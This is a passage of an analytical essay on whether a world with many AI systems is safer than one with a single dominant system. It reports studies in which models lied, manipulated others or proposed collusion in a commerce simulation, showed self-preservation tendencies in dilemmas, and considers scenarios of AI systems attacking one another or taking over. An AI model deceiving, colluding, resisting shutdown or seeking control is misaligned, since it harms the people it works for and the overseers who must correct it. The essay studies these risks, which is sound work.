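*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an even closer relationship in forecasting. On 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, while the usual range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. If n forecasters are equally reliable and each pair's errors have a correlation of r, averaging their forecasts is as useful as averaging

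n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. The three models were therefore worth about 1.2 independent forecasters, and an unlimited number of equally correlated models would be worth only 1.3. With a correlation of 0.2, three people are worth 2.1 and an unlimited number are worth 5.

It is hard to tell from what models write whether they will fail independently. Tieman and Markou (2026, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*) used two measures of how much 38 models differed. One compared the meanings of their answers to open-ended questions. The other compared patterns in the text itself, by testing how much space a compression program saved when it stored two models' answers together. They then scored how often each pair gave the same wrong answer on other tests, on a scale where 0 is chance. Pairs whose answers differed most in meaning scored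 about the same as pairs whose answers differed least (0.139 and 0.141). Pairs that differed most in their textual patterns scored about half as high as those that differed least (0.086 and 0.167). Even the most different pairs failed together more often than chance.

Similarity in open-ended writing is weaker evidence that different models would succeed or fail together. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that different models' answers to 100 open-ended questions were 71 to 82% similar on average. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) argues that much of this similarity comes from answering the same question. Between 20 and 32% of answer pairs that expressed different ideas still passed the original study's threshold for near-identical answers. But *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) compared models with people answering the same questions, and found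 in 13 languages that most pairs of models were more alike than pairs of people. Answers from different models still varied somewhat more than repeated answers from one model, with a similarity of 0.75 compared with 0.86.

None of these studies measures alignment. Two models may give the same wrong answer because they learned from the same websites, and still behave very differently when they have a reason to deceive someone. Tests of misbehaviour are more relevant, and they show larger differences. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) tested 24 models from nine developers in 904 scenarios where behaving well had a drawback, such as having to admit an error. Individual models behaved acceptably in 43 to 90% of the scenarios, and 78% of pairs differed by more than chance would explain. Anthropic's models came first and second, and the second-place model, Claude 4.5 Opus,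 also did the grading. Petrova and Burden found that it hardly favoured Anthropic's models, and its scores were close to those of human graders.

Developers' models also differ in how they misbehave. *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (2026) tested models in loyalty dilemmas and self-preservation dilemmas, and found that some model families had opposite tendencies in the two. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) used more than 300,000 scenarios to make twelve models choose between competing values. Models from different families had systematically different priorities, even though their developers trained them with similar aims.

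*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) searched a simulation of commerce for emails in which AI agents lied, manipulated others or proposed collusion. Every model sent at least one such email in at least half of its runs. The rate had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between versions of one developer's model, but only 2.2 points between developers' averages. Averages vary less than individual results, but if each developer had five versions, differences between versions alone would give the averages a standard deviation of about 4.5 points. The results therefore give no evidence that the choice of developer affected the rate. A single developer that keeps many versions in use might provide as much variety as several developers.

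Some of today's models count as safe and others don't if a safe model only has to behave well in most situations. But if one serious failure is enough for a catastrophe, none of them is safe, since even the best misbehaved in about a tenth of Petrova and Burden's scenarios. All of them were also weak at resisting deliberate attempts to make them misbehave. More powerful systems would probably have to meet the stricter standard of avoiding any serious failure, so differences between models that matter now could stop mattering.

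Developers also rely on similar safety methods. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) point out that combining several alignment techniques helps only to the extent that they fail under different conditions. Similarly, ten companies may be no safer than one if all their techniques fail once a system becomes good at deceiving its trainers.

But even if all systems fail, they may not fail together or for the same purpose. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) found that models' errors became less consistent the longer they reasoned or acted, and that more intelligent models were not reliably more consistent. It suggests that advanced systems will probably fail at complex tasks in ways that don't serve any stable goal. If so, the systems might cause frequent accidents everywhere but would be less likely to attempt a takeover together. However, language models in 2026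 are an uncertain guide to superintelligences, because a system capable of taking over might need to be much more consistent.

### If a multipolar world is only a stage

Bostrom thinks a singleton will probably form eventually. If he is right, a world with many powerful AI systems may be only a stage on the way to one, and how many there are at first could seem not to matter.

That conclusion requires two further premises: that the singleton turns out much the same however it forms, and that the stage before it does no permanent harm. Bostrom's own view that a singleton could be good, bad or neutral is a reason to doubt the first premise. One system might conquer the others, or several might merge into a successor that gives some weight to each one's goals. If humans and their aligned systems hold 20% of all power, a war might give them a 20% chance of controlling everything, while a merger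 on proportional terms would guarantee them a 20% share. A single misaligned system that is dominant from the start has no reason to offer them such a merger.

The length of the multipolar stage also matters, because even a small yearly risk of catastrophic war adds up. Competition could favour careless or selfish systems while it lasted, making them more likely to form the eventual singleton. But a long multipolar stage would give people more time to improve alignment methods before any system became impossible to resist.

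A world dominated by one system could also be temporary, because the system's copies might diverge or its controllers might choose to share power. The singleton hypothesis is a reason not to assume that the first arrangement will last, but that arrangement still helps determine who or what is in charge later.

### Whether both worlds need the same work

Alignment research is the best example of work people can do without knowing how many AI systems there will be. Making alignment easier, for example, would encourage both a developer with close rivals and an impatient developer with no rivals to take more care.

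Yudkowsky and Nate Soares went further in 2025, arguing that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, whoever builds it, because nobody knows how to control one. If they are right, the number of systems makes little difference to the risk, because the first superintelligence would almost certainly be fatal. This argument depends on alignment being extremely difficult, and it does not hold if each system has, for example, a 10% or 50% chance of being misaligned.

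Yudkowsky and Soares want the world to stop trying to build superintelligence. Even if they are right about the danger, and the builder's identity may not matter once a superintelligence exists, the number of possible builders affects how to prevent one from being built. If only two governments could build one, a single treaty between them might be enough. If fifty companies in ten countries could, a treaty would need more members and more inspectors. If anyone with a few thousand chips could, governments might have to control the chips themselves.

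Alignment research may not be the same in both worlds either. A single project could use a method that is slow and expensive but reliable. Ten competing developers would need one that even the most hurried of them was willing to use. Other kinds of work differ more:

| Work | If one system or project dominates | If several remain |
|---|---|---|
| Making alignment reliable | Essential, because no other system could correct a failure | Valuable, especially if one misaligned system could cause a catastrophe |
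| Making alignment cheap | Helpful if the project is impatient | Essential if careful developers would otherwise fall behind |
| Deciding who gives the orders | Urgent, because nobody outside could resist a bad decision | Less urgent, since other controllers could resist |
| Teaching AI systems to bargain without threats | Of little use | Important for avoiding war |
| Treaties and inspections | Useful mainly before one project gains control | Useful for as long as there are rivals |

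People with limited time and money have to choose which safety work to support. Suppose a research programme on bargaining between AI systems would lower the risk of catastrophe by 2 percentage points if several systems remained and not at all if one dominated. An alignment programme that costs the same would lower the risk by 1 point in either case. The bargaining programme is then the better choice if the chance of a multipolar outcome is above 50%. If it would lower the risk by only half a point when several systems remained, the alignment programme is better however likely each outcome is. Polarity makes no difference to the choice only if the same option is best in both cases, as in the second example.

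### Polarity as a stand-in for other facts

People who say that a multipolar world would be safer may really be thinking of a slow takeoff, which would leave more time to notice and correct mistakes. Carlsmith warns against conflating such ideas. A fast takeoff need not leave any one group far ahead, and it need not be a sudden break from earlier trends. Polarity is also easy to confuse with the lag between the first and second groups, the offence-defence balance and how strictly governments regulate AI. If these factors fully determine the risk, someone who already knows them learns nothing more about it from the number of AI systems.

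The number of powerful AI systems can seem to affect safety when it does not. Suppose there are a hundred possible futures, half with a slow takeoff and half with a fast one. A slow takeoff brings a 20% chance of catastrophe and a fast one 60%, regardless of how many systems there are. Forty of the fifty slow takeoffs are multipolar, but only ten of the fifty fast ones are. The average risk is then 28% in the multipolar futures and 52% in the unipolar ones. An observer who knew only that there were several systems would be right to expect a lower risk than if there were one. But a government that split one project into five would not reduce the risk, because the speed of takeoff would stay the same.

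The number of systems can still matter if it changes the other facts. For example, adding AGI projects tends to shorten the lag between them. If a shorter lag makes it harder for one system to dominate, then adding projects does too, even though someone who already knows the lag learns nothing more from the number. An analyst who compares only worlds with the same lag will miss this effect, just as comparing only kitchens with the same air pressure would wrongly suggest that altitude has no effect on the boiling point of water.

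The number of AI systems can also matter when all these facts are the same. Suppose two systems are equally strong, neither is ahead, takeoff is equally fast for both, and both face the same regulations. Stopping an attack takes 1.5 times the resources needed to carry it out, so either system can defeat the other and each has a reason to strike first. Now suppose there is a third system of the same strength and nothing else changes. If one system attacks another and the third helps the victim, the defenders have twice the attacker's resources, more than enough to stop the attack. This makes a lone attack much less attractive, although two of the three could still join forces against the other.

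A list of all the powerful systems, with the strength of each, is a description of polarity. Someone might still argue that what matters here is each system's strength compared with everyone who might oppose it, and that the number of systems is again only a stand-in for that. But if the other facts include that list, polarity adds nothing only because they already describe it.
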